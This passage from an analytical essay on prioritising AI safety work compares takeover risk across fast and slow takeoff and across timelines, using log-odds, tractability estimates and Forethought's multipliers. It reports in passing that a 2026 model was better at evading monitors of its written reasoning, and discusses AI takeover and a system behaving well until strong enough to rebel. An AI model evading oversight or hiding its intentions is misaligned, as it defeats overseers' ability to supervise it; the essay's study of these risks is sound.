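The discussion also includes a model in which the agreement is exact. Suppose that alignment succeeds if the quality of research exceeds an unknown threshold, *T*, and that the quality people achieve follows a logistic distribution with mean *m* and scale *s*. The log-odds of success are then (*m* − *T*)/*s*. Raising *m* by one unit adds 1/*s* to the log-odds whatever the threshold, so an optimist with a low *T* and a pessimist with a high one agree on the increase. The result depends on the shape of the distribution. If quality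 is normally distributed instead, a small improvement adds about twice as much to the log-odds when the mean is three standard deviations below the threshold as when it is at the threshold. The pessimist would then expect a larger increase in the log-odds than the optimist, but still a much smaller increase in the probability of success, measured in percentage points.

Log-odds are less suitable as a goal. *Defence from extinction and log-odds* examines whether the probability of extinction can be transformed to a scale on which every step deserves the same resources. Log-odds do not provide such a scale. Removing one bit, which halves the odds, lowers a 50% risk by about 17 percentage points but a 1% risk by only about half a point. If the stakes are equal, the larger reduction is worth about 33 times as much.

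Maximising average log-odds can lead to worse choices. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post compared a guaranteed 0.5% chance of survival with an even gamble between 0.1% and 1%. The gamble is better because it gives a 0.55% chance overall, but its average log-odds correspond to a chance of about 0.32%, so someone maximising average log-odds would reject it. Yudkowsky answered that people should aim for absolute probability in the long run. He recommended log-odds as a guide to the next step while many more steps are needed to leave the flat part of the curve.

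### How far the outcome is settled

Karnofsky rejected Yudkowsky's premise. He thought humanity had a better than 10% chance of avoiding AI takeover even if the communities working on the problem stopped growing and produced no surprising insights. In his view, humanity is not stuck at the bottom of the success curve, and the outcome could still go in many directions, which is when extra effort is most valuable. By the formula, a given improvement in log-odds lowers the risk by at least nine times as many percentage points when the risk is between 10% and 90% as when it is 99%.

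Karnofsky's argument rests on how little anyone knows. Aligning AI systems of roughly human ability could turn out to be easy or very hard. If it is easy, aligned systems could greatly outnumber misaligned ones and help with research and security. Fairly simple measures might also be enough, such as training some AI systems to find evidence that others are dangerous. He conceded that many people would find this picture vague and wishful. It gives a reason not to be certain of disaster, but it doesn't provide a measured risk for the formula.

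Position on the curve also affects which work looks useful. Karnofsky described a common view that humanity needs a miracle, so little matters except buying time and supporting exceptionally brilliant people. If the outcome is open, many ordinary improvements in research, standards, security and communication also matter. Yudkowsky applied the same logic to his own effort, writing that he had worked hardest when he put the chance of survival around 50% and had since begun to work a little less hard.

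A planner who isn't sure of the risk can't simply put an average into the formula. Forethought illustrates this with a city council that has a 50% chance of passing a bill, for either of two reasons. If the councillors are undecided, lobbying a few of them might change the result. If they will all follow a mayor who has already decided, and the lobbyist doesn't know which way, lobbying them achieves little.

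In Forethought's model, each unit of effort changes the log-odds by a fixed amount, *α*, and the planner has a range of beliefs about the underlying probability. If *r̄* is the average of those beliefs, the expected effect of a unit of effort is

*α* × (*r̄* × (1 − *r̄*) − variance of *r*)

If a planner knows that the risk is 50%, the expression in brackets is 0.25. If the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 99%, the average risk is still 50%, but the expression falls to 0.0099 and the work is worth about 1/25 as much.

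Such extreme beliefs are unusual. Forethought applies the model to the chance that humanity, if it survives, achieves a mostly great future. Its best guess spans a very wide range, and this uncertainty lowers the expected effect of work on that chance by about 60%. The reduction is smaller for work on survival, because Forethought thinks people know more about the chance of surviving. Forethought describes even a twofold change as small compared with the other unknowns.

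The variance penalty is one reason to divide the future into scenarios before estimating tractability. The risks of 60% and 10% in the earlier worked example have a probability-weighted average of 25%, which gives an *r* × (1 − *r*) of 0.1875. Calculating *r* × (1 − *r*) within each scenario and then taking the weighted average gives 0.3 × 0.24 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.135. A planner who used the average risk would overstate the effect of a general push by nearly 40%.

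Dividing the future this way can also give an unlikely scenario most of the weight. Suppose a pessimist gives a 90% chance that the risk is 99% and a 10% chance that it is 50%. If an intervention shifts the log-odds by the same amount in both cases, nearly three quarters of its expected benefit comes from the less likely one. Yudkowsky warned against going further and assuming that the favourable case is true. People who make one convenient assumption tend to make others, and a plan that rests on three independent assumptions, each with a 10% chance of being true, has a one in a thousand chance of fitting the real world.

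Forethought is cautious about its model because *α* varies enormously between problems and can vary within one. The formula also requires *α* to be independent of the underlying probability. If the facts that make a takeover likely also make research less productive, the expected effect in high-risk scenarios is lower than the formula implies.

### Sixty times or twenty-four times

How AI risks compare can depend on what "equally tractable" means, as a 2025 exchange shows. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse argued that rapid AI progress would bring many challenges besides takeover, including new weapons and AI-enabled autocracies. Greg Colbourn objected in a comment on the paper that takeover matters far more than the rest, because it is the default outcome and would prevent the others from arising.

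Moorhouse compared a person who puts takeover risk at 60% with one who puts it at 1%. If work on takeover and work on other challenges have the same marginal tractability and neglectedness, he wrote, the first person should consider takeover work 60 times as important as the second does. The first person should value other work about 0.4 times (40/99) as much as the second does, because that work helps only if there is no takeover.

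The factor of 60 holds if tractability means the share of the risk that work removes. If both people expect the work to lower the risk by the same number of points, they value it equally. If they agree on the push in log-odds, the ratio is

(0.6 × 0.4) ÷ (0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 24

Colbourn answered that his estimate was about 90%, and substituted 90 for 60 in the comparison. The next table extends the comparison to 99%. Each figure is a multiple of the value that the person with a 1% estimate would give to the same work.

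| Estimated takeover risk | Takeover work, same share removed | Takeover work, same push in log-odds | Other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60 | 24 | 0.40 |
| 90% | 90 | 9 | 0.10 |
| 99% | 99 | 1 | 0.01 |

With shares, greater pessimism always makes takeover work more valuable. With log-odds, its value falls once the risk passes 50%, and someone who puts the risk at 99% values the work no more than someone who puts it at 1%. But the value of other work falls too. Dividing the log-odds column by the last column gives 60, 90 and about 99, so a pessimist should still favour takeover work over other work much more strongly than an optimist does. The low chance of success matters more when choosing between scenarios, because effort aimed at a scenario with a 99% risk could go to one whose outcome is less certain.

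Colbourn also disputed the assumption of equal tractability. He thought that nobody had shown that alignment is possible even in principle, and that the only viable solution was to stop anyone from building superintelligence. Another commenter replied that people can assign a non-trivial probability to alignment being possible without a theory that proves it. If Colbourn is right, *d* is almost zero for technical research but not for work on a moratorium, so a single estimate for "takeover work" would hide the difference.

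Moorhouse accepted that a very high risk of takeover should lead to a strong focus on it, but argued that a problem can undermine all the others without deserving all the effort. A car crash on the way to the ceremony would ruin a wedding, but couples don't spend most of the wedding budget on car safety. Colbourn thought the analogy failed because crashes are unlikely. In a later reply on his paper with MacAskill, Moorhouse repeated the point and added that existing work on preventing takeover was embarrassingly inadequate.

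### Logarithmic returns and the hundredfold range

If tractability could vary without limit, a planner could dismiss any scenario, however high its stakes, by calling it intractable. Kwa argues that such a dismissal usually needs more support than people give it. In his example, Amy thinks one cause is 300 times larger than another, and Bernard replies that the larger cause might be 100 times less tractable, which Kwa considers a very strong claim.

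Kwa measures tractability as 80,000 Hours does, by the share of a problem that one doubling of resources would solve, and takes 10% as a baseline. A problem ten times less tractable would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, to reach an expected 10%. Kwa thinks that most problems that are solvable in theory are easier than this. With 1,000 times the resources, he would give humanity much better than a 10% chance of starting a Mars colony or solving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open question in mathematics. One doubling would almost completely solve a problem ten times more tractable than the baseline, and such opportunities are rare if the problem is also large and neglected. Most problems therefore fall between a tenth of the baseline and ten times the baseline, a 100-fold range.

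The argument assumes logarithmic returns. Cotton-Barratt offered some empirical evidence for this. If returns are logarithmic and resources grow exponentially, progress should be steady over time. The number of new drugs approved in the United States has grown roughly in a straight line, even though resources have risen exponentially. In 1978, the philosopher Nicholas Rescher had reported a similar pattern for first-rate scientific discoveries.

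The evidence is weaker for young fields. Cotton-Barratt cites Roland Wagner-Döbler, who compared the number of first-rate contributors with the total number and found a logarithmic relation in mature fields but a square-root relation in new ones. Cotton-Barratt was unsure how well such counts measure progress. With square-root returns, each doubling adds more than the one before, so past results would understate what the next doubling of a young field could achieve.

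Researchers can also estimate tractability from a steady trend. If spending on medical research grows by 3% a year and people gain six months of healthy life expectancy each decade, each 3% increase in total resources is worth about 0.6 months. Researchers can't do the same calculation for AI takeover, because nobody can observe the risk falling from year to year. They have to rely on judgement or on proxies such as progress in alignment research.

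Kwa names several exceptions:

- Some problems have linear returns. Clearing a pile of rubbish from a yard costs about the same per load until it is gone.
- A problem may have no solution even in theory, as may be true of teleportation.
- Researchers may have no plan of attack. The mathematician Richard Hamming said that he and his colleagues at Bell Labs never worked on time travel, teleportation or antigravity for this reason.

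People disagree about whether AI alignment is one of the exceptions. One commenter quoted Rob Bensinger of MIRI as saying that the institute saw no promising angle of attack on the core problem. Another estimated that alignment researchers had already spent at least 100,000 hours (20 people working 20 hours a week for five years) without agreeing on a solution, and suggested that this was evidence of unusual difficulty. Kwa replied to a similar point with the example of a school student who has spent 100 hours on a mathematics problem. He would put the chance of success in the next 100 hours above 1%, unless there were strong signs that the problem was beyond the student. The commenter thought that less than 1% could be reasonable if the student had run out of methods and had no way to learn new ones.

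Other commenters questioned the argument itself. One asked whether Kwa had assumed his conclusion. Kwa answered that he had assumed only that tractability changes little as a problem becomes less neglected, and derived from this that it varies little between problems. Another objection is that a field may have almost no resources because they would be hard to use there. A commenter who had looked into adaptation to extreme heat found no organisations to fund.

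Work on a risk can also do harm, and a range of only positive values for tractability excludes that possibility. A commenter cited Luke Muehlhauser, who had examined many AI governance proposals, as saying that nearly all of them seemed as likely to make things worse as better. Such a proposal could have an expected effect close to zero even if its actual effect, good or bad, is large.

Kwa's range is also defined in shares of the problem, which matters when it is applied to scenarios with very different risks. At his baseline, doubling the resources would lower a 10% takeover risk to 9%, or by about 0.17 bits. It would lower a 99% risk to 89.1%, or by 3.6 bits, about 21 times as much. Someone who believes that takeover is nearly certain is unlikely to expect so much from one doubling, and would probably say that there is no plan of attack. Where the range does hold, a difference in tractability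 could still outweigh a tenfold difference in stakes, but not a 300-fold one.

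## Fast takeoff: high risk and disputed tractability

Many people think fast takeoff is both the most dangerous way for AI to develop and the hardest to influence. If they are right, the potential loss is large, but additional work would do little to reduce it. In 2014, however, Cotton-Barratt and Ord advised technical safety researchers to focus mainly on fast takeoff.

By their definition, a fast takeoff might last days, weeks or months, and a slow one years or decades. Ajeya Cotra, in *Not all short timelines are created equal*, prefers to measure takeoff speed by progress in physical technology. She asks how much faster than the old human pace fields such as batteries and robotics would advance once AI can do all the intellectual work. Even in the scenario she calls slow, the world becomes unrecognisable within a few years. "Slow" can therefore mean anything from a few years to several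 decades, and the argument about tractability depends on which meaning is used.

### Why fast takeoff looks worse

A fast takeoff gives less warning. Buck Shlegeris (2022), in *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work*, expects that the risk of takeover would then never look much more obvious than it did when he wrote. In a slow takeoff, many of the same problems would appear first in weaker systems that can't cause a catastrophe, and companies would work on them there.

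A fast takeoff also leaves less time to react. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* describes a scenario that Tom Davidson of Forethought has studied, in which companies run thousands or millions of AI systems as researchers at once. Davidson thinks perhaps only a few dozen people now drive the field's biggest innovations. One set of interviews with AI researchers suggested that progress could become two to twenty times faster. If a thorough safety check takes three months and a new generation of AI arrives every six months, each check finishes before the next generation arrives. If a new generation arrives every month, developers will have built three more by the time the check is complete.

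Finally, people have less opportunity to use weaker AI systems for safety work. Shlegeris expects developers to routinely use their existing systems to help evaluate new ones. This should work best when the new system is only slightly more capable than the old one, but in a fast takeoff the gap could become large within weeks.

All three problems raise the takeover risk, *r*. They also lower tractability, because a good plan achieves little if nobody has time to carry it out. Cotton-Barratt and Ord add that a slow takeoff is more likely to leave several groups with advanced AI, so the outcome would depend less on any one system, even one that behaved well until it was strong enough to rebel. This consideration mainly affects *r*. They were unsure whether a world with several such groups would be better overall.

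However, a slow takeoff isn't automatically safe. Years of increasingly capable AI without a disaster might persuade people that the warnings were exaggerated. Small risks can also add up. Fifty steps that each carry an independent 1% risk of catastrophe give a total risk of about 40%.

### The 2014 argument

Cotton-Barratt and Ord agreed that slow takeoff is probably safer. Their case for concentrating on fast takeoff follows from the reasons why:

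1. Researchers working today don't know what form advanced AI will take, so some of their work will turn out to be irrelevant. In a slow takeoff, later researchers would understand the threat better, which could make their work several times more valuable.
2. The danger would also look imminent to far more people. Public support for safety work might match or exceed support for work on climate change, and the total amount of safety work could be hundreds of times what people had done before.
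3. Some research has to happen in sequence, so a late surge of people can't fully replace an early start. But the volume of extra work would probably outweigh this, and a slower takeoff also leaves more time for work in sequence.
4. A fast takeoff would allow much less safety work in total. Since extra work usually achieves more where there is less of it, a unit of work done today should have a larger marginal effect if takeoff is fast.

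The conclusion covers direct technical work, but they thought it was a mistake to assume a fast takeoff when making decisions that could change takeoff speed.

The argument depends mostly on its second premise, which is a guess by analogy with climate change. A hundredfold increase takes 6.6 doublings, so if the amount of safety work doubled every year, the increase would take nearly seven years. To fit within a two-year takeoff, the work would have to double about every three and a half months. A takeoff that Cotra would call slow may therefore be too short for the increase the argument assumes.

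If companies can run a million AI researchers, they could assign some to safety, so even a takeoff lasting months might include a great deal of safety work. That would shrink the difference between the scenarios, provided people could trust the results and chose to use computing power for this work. In the 2014 essay, the extra safety work comes from human researchers and society's response.

### The hundredfold test

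Numbers show how strong an objection to the argument has to be. Let *W* be the total amount of safety work people do in a scenario before the danger passes, and let *t* be the number of percentage points by which one doubling of that work lowers the risk. If returns are logarithmic, one more unit of work lowers the risk by

*t* ÷ (*W* × ln 2)

Suppose that people do 1,000 person-years of work in a fast takeoff and 100,000 in a slow one, and that doubling the work lowers the risk by two percentage points in either case. The next person-year then lowers the risk by about 0.003 points in the fast takeoff and 0.00003 in the slow one, a hundredth as much. If the stakes are equal, slow takeoff has higher leverage only if doubling the work there reduces risk by more than 100 times as much as in a fast one. If doubling still lowers the risk by two points in the slow takeoff, it would have to lower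 the risk by less than 0.02 points in the fast one.

That condition is demanding because it requires a difference in tractability as large as Kwa's entire hundredfold range for solvable problems. However, the break-even ratio depends on how tractability is measured, and Kwa measured it as a share of the problem. The next table assumes a 10% risk in slow takeoff and shows how many times less tractable per doubling fast takeoff would have to be for the two scenarios to have equal leverage.

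| Risk in fast takeoff | Tractability in points | As a share of the risk | In log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 600 | 267 |
| 99% | 100 | 990 | 11 |

An objection based on a 99% risk is strongest when the effect of work is measured in log-odds, because an elevenfold disadvantage is then enough. Someone who thinks that disaster is almost certain in a fast takeoff, and that work shifts the log-odds by the same amount in both scenarios, already accepts most of what the objection requires.

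The first worked example above gave slow takeoff more weight. It assumed that one unit of effort would lower the risk by 0.06 points in fast takeoff and 0.1 points in slow takeoff. If slow takeoff also attracts 100 times as much work, doubling the work on it would lower the risk by about 167 times as many points as doubling the work on fast takeoff. Anyone who accepts both assumptions needs to explain why the difference is so large.

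The test compares leverage, so it leaves out how likely each scenario is. Including probability changes the break-even ratio considerably. This table again measures tractability in points and assumes equal stakes.

| Probability of fast takeoff | 10 times more work in slow takeoff | 100 times more | 300 times more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 100 | 300 |
| 30% | 4.3 | 43 | 129 |
| 10% | 1.1 | 11 | 33 |
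| 1% | 0.1 | 1 | 3 |

If fast takeoff has a 1% chance, slow takeoff brings 100 times more work, and tractability per doubling is the same in both, the two scenarios get almost equal weight. If the chance of fast takeoff is below 1%, it gets less weight than slow takeoff unless it has some other advantage.

The value of additional work also depends on the shape of returns. With the square-root returns that Cotton-Barratt cited for young fields, 100 times more work makes the next unit worth a tenth as much, while linear returns leave its value unchanged. AI safety may be young enough for square-root returns to apply at first, but it probably won't be after growing a hundredfold.

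### Where the work falls on the success curve

A reader of the 2014 essay asked whether its conclusion depends on how hopeful people are about alignment in each kind of takeoff. On a curve of success against the amount of work, the small amount done in a fast takeoff might fall on the flat left end, where a little more work barely changes the chance of success.

A commenter replied that this calls for an adjustment, but probably a modest one. To them, none of the existing arguments about the difficulty of the problem seemed robust, so people should consider a broad range of difficulties. They found the S-shape plausible if the horizontal axis showed the amount of work on a logarithmic scale, in which case an extra unit of work probably achieves more towards the left of the curve than in the middle. They thought an S-shape on a linear scale was conceivable, but would require a very good understanding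 of the problem.

The disagreement can be put in numbers. Let *M* be the amount of work that gives a 50% chance of success. Each doubling of the work doubles the odds of success on a shallow curve and multiplies them by eight on a steep one. The table shows how many times more an extra unit of work achieves in fast takeoff than in slow takeoff, assuming throughout that 100 times more work is done in the slow case.

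| Work in fast takeoff | Work in slow takeoff | Shallow curve | Steep curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| *M* | 100 × *M* | 2,550 | 25 million |
| 0.1 × *M* | 10 × *M* | 100 | 100 |
| 0.01 × *M* | *M* | 3.9 | 0.0004 |

On the shallow curve, fast takeoff ranks higher even in the last row, where its chance of success is only 1%. The steep curve reverses the ranking there, because the chance of success in a fast takeoff is one in a million and a little more work leaves it close to zero. So the reader's objection holds if the problem is very hard and people know roughly how hard. If a planner's uncertainty about difficulty spans many orders of magnitude, returns are roughly logarithmic on average, and the factor goes back to about 100.

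### Steering later work

The hundredfold discount applies to work that only adds to the total amount of work. Early work can also change what later researchers do. Ord calls this course setting in an essay on the timing of work against existential risk. He recommends more of it in the near term, along with work that helps the field grow and improve.

If one early person-year makes all the later work in a slow takeoff with 100,000 person-years 0.1% more effective, it has the same effect as adding 100 person-years. Each of those is worth a hundredth of a person-year in the fast takeoff, so the early person-year is worth as much as a person-year of direct research in the fast takeoff. The size of the later workforce doesn't affect this result, because with logarithmic returns, a 0.1% improvement in a million person-years lowers the risk by the same amount as a 0.1% improvement in 100,000.

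Founding a research area or finding a better way to test models might make later work 0.1% more effective, but most individual projects probably don't. A mistaken research agenda could do equal harm by making later work 0.1% less effective.

Ord also discusses nearsightedness, the difficulty of aiming work at a distant problem. If research during a slow takeoff is three times as useful per hour as research today, the 99,000 later person-years count as 297,000 of today's. A person-year of research today is then worth about 1/300 of one in the fast takeoff, instead of 1/100. Saving the money to hire a researcher later restores the figure to about 1/100. Nearsightedness is therefore a reason to postpone specific research meant for a slow takeoff.

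Uncertainty about whether today's methods will apply to future systems also lowers the expected value of work on fast takeoff. If the methods have only a one-in-five chance of fitting the systems that eventually take off, the work is worth a fifth of what it would be if they were certain to fit. But waiting for better information is less attractive than it is for slow takeoff, because there may be no time to use it.

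### Finding the neglected part

Shlegeris thinks takeoff speed changes which work is useful. In a fast takeoff, people worried about existential risk would probably do most of the alignment research, so they can pick a technical problem and try to solve it. In a slow takeoff, they would in effect be collaborating with a much larger group of future researchers who are less worried about catastrophe, so they should try to predict which problems those researchers will neglect.

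His examples are methods that safety researchers had proposed for supervising capable AI. In debate, AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge an answer. In adversarial training, developers search for inputs on which a model behaves badly and train it to do better. Shlegeris came to think that companies would use simple versions of such methods anyway, and that the people who proposed them contributed mainly by working out how far the methods could go. On this view, choosing a research project in a slow takeoff depends on guessing what will become obvious to other people, and when.

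The total amount of safety work can therefore overstate how crowded a particular problem is. Suppose that the 1,000 person-years in the fast takeoff are split evenly among ten problems, so each gets 100. In the slow takeoff, companies put 99,500 person-years into nine problems that affect their products and only 500 into the tenth. If doubling the work on the tenth problem is equally useful in both scenarios, an extra person-year on it is worth a fifth as much in the slow takeoff, rather than the hundredth implied by the totals. A planner who can identify the tenth problem has far less reason to ignore slow takeoff.

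In a later analysis of the "safety tax", the extra effort needed to make AI safe, Cotton-Barratt considers where effort is needed as well as how large the risk is. For instance, most of a 10% risk in slow takeoff might come from companies failing to use methods that already work. More technical research would then do little to reduce the risk, however large the stakes, while inspections or regulation could reduce it a lot. A 60% risk in fast takeoff might come from having no reliable method at all. A single tractability figure for each scenario would hide this difference, so the estimate has to specify the kind of work.

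### The evidence in late 2026

Most of the recent evidence concerns the probability of a fast takeoff, particularly how much AI is speeding up its own development. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models two feedback loops. In the first, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps find better algorithms. In the second, past improvements in algorithms can make the next ones easier or harder to find. An elasticity measures the strength of each link.

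Progress accelerates even without growth in human labour or computing power if the strengths of the two loops add up to more than 1. Suppose, with invented values, that a 1% improvement in algorithms makes AI 0.5% more capable, and that a 1% rise in capability speeds up the search for new algorithms by 0.8%. This loop has a strength of 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. If the other loop, the direct effect of past improvements, adds another 0.4, the total is 0.8, and progress gradually slows when other inputs stop growing. If a 1% rise in capability instead sped up the search by 1.4%, the total would be 1.1 and progress would accelerate.

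They applied the model using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests of AI systems. They calculated that each extra point on the index would have to raise the productivity of AI research by at least 15% to sustain an acceleration. They roughly estimated the actual figure at about 9% since the launch of coding agents, though it appeared to be rising. In an informal note for METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, two of the nine economists wrote that shortages of data or computing power could end an acceleration early. They did not find the evidence for any such limit overwhelming, and couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

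Other estimates differ widely. Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), calculated that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, compared with less than twice as strong on the figures from Cunningham and colleagues, though he acknowledged that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, found that capability can head towards infinity in a finite time, the most extreme case, only if the time taken by each trip around the loop falls rapidly towards zero. Infinitely many generations would fit into a year if they took six months, three months, one and a half months and so on, but at most about twelve would fit if each took at least a month. A fast takeoff doesn't need infinite growth, however, so his result limits its most extreme form more than it lowers its probability.

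Evidence from Anthropic has since pointed towards faster progress. In July 2026, the company reported that Claude Opus 5 did not cross its threshold for a dramatic acceleration caused by AI. In the later system card for Claude Opus 5.5, it estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR spent eleven weeks, from August to October, examining Anthropic's internal data. Luisa Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR's best guess in November was that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the company's use of AI.

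These figures are uncertain. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) lists several of METR's own cautions. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the improvement, and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next twelve months but had little confidence in this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* also discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

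Doubling the rate of progress also falls far short of a fast takeoff, since ten years of development would still take five, which is slow by the 2014 definition. The finding matters more if the acceleration continues. A planner who raised the probability of fast takeoff from 10% to 30% in response would raise the break-even ratio from 11 to 43, assuming 100 times more work in slow takeoff.

Rapid progress in AI research might not bring equally rapid progress elsewhere. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow abilities, which help improve AI, from broad ones, which matter in the wider economy. If only narrow abilities accelerated, people might have longer to respond before AI could take over. This affects how risky a fast takeoff would be, as well as how likely one is.

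OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, covers GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's first publicly released model to meet its High threshold for AI self-improvement. In some tests, the model was better than its predecessor at evading systems that monitor its written reasoning, according to a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Developers hope to use such monitoring to supervise AI that does research. If monitoring becomes less reliable as models improve, takeover risk rises, and work that depends on monitoring becomes less tractable. Work on other ways of supervising AI could become more valuable, especially if a fast takeoff leaves little time to develop them.

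Paul Christiano's views have changed too. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) describes him as a longstanding believer in a relatively gradual takeoff who now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon. His warning is about the probability of disaster, which leaves open how much an additional researcher could do about it.

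## Short and long timelines: the two factors estimated separately

Planners also divide the future by date. The usual case for concentrating on short timelines is that they are more neglected, as in the 2014 argument about fast takeoff, and that takeover is more likely in them. In a January 2026 Forethought note on short timelines, Mia Taylor and Will MacAskill examined this reasoning by estimating the stakes at each date separately from the amount of risk people could remove. By their estimates, the stakes are highest if full automation of AI research comes around 2035, and the best date to focus on depends on the kind of work and who does it. They described the note as rough research and said they had less confidence than usual in its methods and conclusions.

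### Two ways of enlarging a rectangle

Forethought draws the long-run future as a rectangle. The height is the chance of avoiding AI takeover, and the width is the value of the future if takeover is avoided. If a takeover leaves nothing of value, the area is the expected value of the future. In its earlier essays, Forethought called the height Surviving and the width Flourishing.

Work can make the rectangle taller or wider. Lowering takeover risk adds a strip along the top, the takeover impact, and improving the future adds a strip down the side, the trajectory impact. The newsletter version, Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?*, includes the algebra. If *P* is the chance of avoiding takeover and *K* is the value of the future without one, and the work changes them from *P*₀ and *K*₀ to *P*₁ and *K*₁, the total gain is

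(*P*₁ − *P*₀) × *K*₀ + *P*₁ × (*K*₁ − *K*₀)

In an invented example, a project raises the chance of avoiding takeover from 70% to 71% and the value of the future from 0.20 to 0.21. The takeover impact is 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.002, and the trajectory impact is 0.71 × 0.01 = 0.0071. The trajectory calculation uses 71% so that the combined effect of the two increases is counted once.

The size of each strip depends on the side of the rectangle that the work doesn't change. People who argue about timelines often compare only the risk reductions they could achieve at each date. For takeover work, this comparison is valid only if the rectangle has the same width at every date.

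### What changes with the date

In Forethought's 2027 scenario, one of today's leading American companies very likely develops advanced AI first. Software improvements rapidly increase AI capabilities, few industries outside software have adopted AI, and no binding international agreement covers the most powerful systems. In the 2035 scenario, the United States probably still leads, but China has a substantial chance of overtaking it. Governments and companies will also have had a decade to get used to AI at its early-2026 level. By 2045, the two countries are about equally likely to lead.

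Several of these changes make the future without a takeover better if AI arrives later. Takeoff is probably slower, partly because the feedback loops that could drive it run at different speeds. AI can improve its own software quickly, design better chips more slowly, and expand chip production more slowly still. Forethought expects the faster loops to be automated earlier. Institutions then have more time to respond, and another eight to eighteen years of science and philosophy may lead to better responses. The extra time helps most with dangers that nearly everyone would want to prevent if they saw them coming, such as pandemics, and least with the corruption of people's values.

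Other changes make the future worse. A later date gives authoritarian governments a greater chance of controlling the technology. It also means more years in which AI can help someone make a biological weapon but can't yet protect everyone against it, and in which great powers might fight over who gets ahead.

### Four estimates for each date

To combine these effects, Taylor and MacAskill assumed that most of the expected value of the future lies in the chance of a near-best outcome. They divided that chance into four probabilities:

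- **Avoiding extreme concentration of power:** fewer than 20 people do not end up controlling almost all the world's resources.
- **Avoiding other catastrophes:** no pandemic, war or similar disaster causes extinction or badly damages the prospects of the survivors.
- **Empowering good-enough values:** enough people have values that would lead them to a near-best future after careful reflection.
- **Avoiding failures of reflection or aggregation:** people do not lock in their values too early, and groups with different values manage to trade instead of threatening or blocking one another.

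Each probability assumes no AI takeover and that the items above it on the list have gone well. A fifth factor, the chance of a near-best future once all four have gone well, is set to 1 at every date because neither author had a strong view on how it varies. The products are therefore multipliers for comparing dates and do not forecast how good the future will be.

| | Taylor 2027 | Taylor 2035 | Taylor 2045 | MacAskill 2027 | MacAskill 2035 | MacAskill 2045 |
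|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| Avoiding other catastrophes | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Empowering good-enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| Avoiding failures of reflection or aggregation | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| Published multiplier | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |
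| Recomputed product | 0.210 | 0.275 | 0.157 | 0.0436 | 0.0681 | 0.0420 |

Taylor's published multiplier of 0.14 for 2045 is wrong, because its factors, 0.75 × 0.95 × 0.55 × 0.40, multiply to 0.157. The other multipliers match the products of their factors to within about 0.005.

Taylor's reasoning about power shows why her estimates peak in the middle. She considered which country might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate every rival. She gave the United States an 85%, 55% or 35% chance of this at the three dates, and put the risk of a coup in that case at 22%, 10% or 7%. She gave China a 10%, 30% or 50% chance, with about an even chance that extreme concentration of power would follow. Multiplying these gives the following risks:

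| Source of extreme concentration of power | 2027 | 2035 | 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| American advantage | 18.7% | 5.5% | 2.5% |
| Chinese advantage | 5.0% | 15.0% | 25.0% |
| Total | 23.7% | 20.5% | 27.5% |

The American risk falls quickly between 2027 and 2035, because takeoff is slower and people are better prepared. After that, the growing Chinese risk outweighs any further improvement. These inputs imply about a 73% chance of avoiding extreme concentration in 2045, slightly below the 75% in her table. Using 73% would lower the 2045 product to about 0.152, still too high to match the published 0.14.

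### The break-even rule

Taylor and MacAskill put the value of a future under AI control at zero, so the stakes equal the value of the future without a takeover. Work aimed at 2027 then has higher leverage than work aimed at 2035 if

(risk reduction in 2027) ÷ (risk reduction in 2035) > (value in 2035) ÷ (value in 2027)

The right-hand side is the break-even ratio. On Taylor's figures it is 0.27 ÷ 0.21 = 1.29, so a person should work on 2027 scenarios only if they could reduce takeover risk there by at least 29% more than in 2035 scenarios. On MacAskill's figures, they would need to reduce it by at least 54% more. For example, someone who could lower the risk by one percentage point in a 2035 scenario would need to lower it by about 1.3 points in a 2027 scenario on Taylor's figures, or about 1.5 points on MacAskill's.

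| Break-even ratio | Taylor, published | Taylor, recomputed | MacAskill, published | MacAskill, recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2035 value ÷ 2027 value | 1.29 | 1.31 | 1.54 | 1.56 |
| 2035 value ÷ 2045 value | 1.93 | 1.75 | 1.58 | 1.62 |

Correcting Taylor's 2045 figure lowers her ratio of 2035 to 2045 from 1.93 to about 1.75. Forethought advised preferring 2045 over 2035 only for work that would reduce risk by 58% to 93% more in the 2045 scenario. The recomputed range is 62% to 75%, so Taylor and MacAskill agree more closely than they appear to in the note. Neither author's ranking of the three dates changes, although MacAskill's figures for 2027 and 2045 differ by only 4%.

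The rule leaves out how likely each date is. If a planner thinks the 2035 scenario is twice as likely as the 2027 one, the break-even ratios double, to about 2.6 on Taylor's figures and 3.1 on MacAskill's.

### How easily the ranking could change

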